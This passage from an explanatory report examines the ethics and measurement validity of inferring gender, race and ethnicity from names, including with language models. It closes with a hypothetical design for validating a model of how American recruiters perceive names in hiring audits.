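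The objection about power applies even to accurate labels, because people seldom know that a program has labelled them and have no way to change the label. Gautam and colleagues point to a published list of gender labels for authors in their own field, which other researchers later used. Datasets like it misgender some scientists and list others under names they no longer use. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* calls such predictions "uncontestable, normalizing, and misgendering", and finds nothing that makes them legitimate.

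More accurate inference of ethnicity from names can do more harm. Dasanaike used a language model to estimate from names on voter rolls that 1.0 percent of Armenia's voters were Yezidis, a small minority, compared with 1.2 percent in the census. Anyone else with the rolls could use the same prompt to list likely Yezidis. Dasanaike also presents language models as a way around the barriers to collecting ethnic data in France and Turkey. France's ban is a deliberate decision about what anyone may record, and a researcher who infers the information from names overrides it.

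Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, preferred asking people their gender but called automated inference "unavoidable" in large studies of historical publications. Yet a year later, in a paper with two colleagues, they concluded that gender-inclusive studies of publications would become possible "only when no names or photographs are used as proxies for gender". Lockhart and colleagues quote that conclusion and extend it to race. They also point out that researchers already do without guessing people's sexuality, disability or class, although the information would often be useful.

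Refusing to infer race or ethnicity from names also has drawbacks. The review of biomedical research reports that poor ethnicity data in Scottish health records hid a 68 percent higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers. Discrimination is also harder to detect at a bank that keeps no record of race, so banning proxies for race can protect the bank more than its customers.

The Scottish example supports asking people more than it supports guessing from names, since nothing suggests that names would have identified the group. The same review cites a study in which datasets that assigned race by various methods, including statistical guesses, misclassified more than 80 percent of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Disparities affecting small groups like these stay hidden whether race is inferred badly or not inferred at all.

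Name proxies are easiest to defend for estimating a gap between large groups, when researchers have checked the tool on people from the population being studied and publish no individual labels. Gautam and colleagues, who reject inferring identity from names even for a good cause, would still object. These conditions address most of their objections about evidence, but not their objection about consent, which researchers can meet only by asking people.

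### A model of how recruiters read names

Suppose a university team wants a language model to predict how American recruiters read names, so that other researchers can choose names for correspondence audits. The team would have to specify

- **the use:** predicting perceptions of invented applicants' names, and never labelling real applicants
- **the population:** for example, people who screened applications for office jobs in the United States in 2027
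- **the names:** full names as they appear on a résumé, including ordinary ones such as Ashley Jackson
- **the question:** its exact wording and answer choices, including "none", with race and class asked of the same person
- **the output:** the share of recruiters who would give each answer.

Choosing names to test a model is difficult because published lists differ. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names for Black and white people from three published sources that researchers often use, and no name appeared in all three. One list of 50 Black men's names, from the Southern voter files, includes Ibrahima and Mamadou, which recruiters might take for West African immigrants' names. A team that tested its model on only one list would learn little about how it handles names on the others.

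The team should use names that nobody has surveyed, fix the prompt in advance, and collect recruiters' answers before it looks at the model's. Dasanaike found that accuracy ranged from 75.7 to 81.3 percent across six wordings of the same request. Oldenhof and colleagues tried eight answer formats with their models. A team that picks the best of eight after seeing the answers will overstate its model's performance.

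If 600 recruiters each read 20 of 120 names, each name gets 100 answers. For a name that 65 percent of recruiters read as Black, the standard error is 4.8 points. Even a perfect model would seem to miss by nearly 4 points on average for such a name, so the team needs a second panel of recruiters for comparison.

How large an error is acceptable depends on the intended use. By the earlier formula for misread names, if the model overstates by 10 points how many recruiters read a name as Black, researchers will overestimate the gap they will record by a tenth of the true gap. If the true gap is 5 points, the overestimate is half a point, which would matter little in most audits, but a 40-point error on a name like Madison Bolden would matter a great deal.

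The model also has to beat simpler methods. One is to calculate the shares from birth records and census surnames, although this gave too high a figure for Jasmine Jackson. Another is to reuse the published surveys of American adults. If either matches recruiters' perceptions as well as the model does, the project doesn't need a model, which is one of the questions Gautam and colleagues ask at the start. If the model does better, the team would have to repeat part of the survey whenever the model changes, and at least every few years, because perceptions of names change.

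Finally, the team has to decide what to release. Lockhart and colleagues recommend that developers separate names with little data from names with plenty of data and mixed results. Here that would mean separating names for which the team can't predict recruiters' perceptions from names that recruiters disagree about. A table of predicted shares for a fixed list of names, labelled with the population and date, would give audit designers what they need. A tool that accepted any name would let an employer enter its real applicants' names and get a likely race for each.
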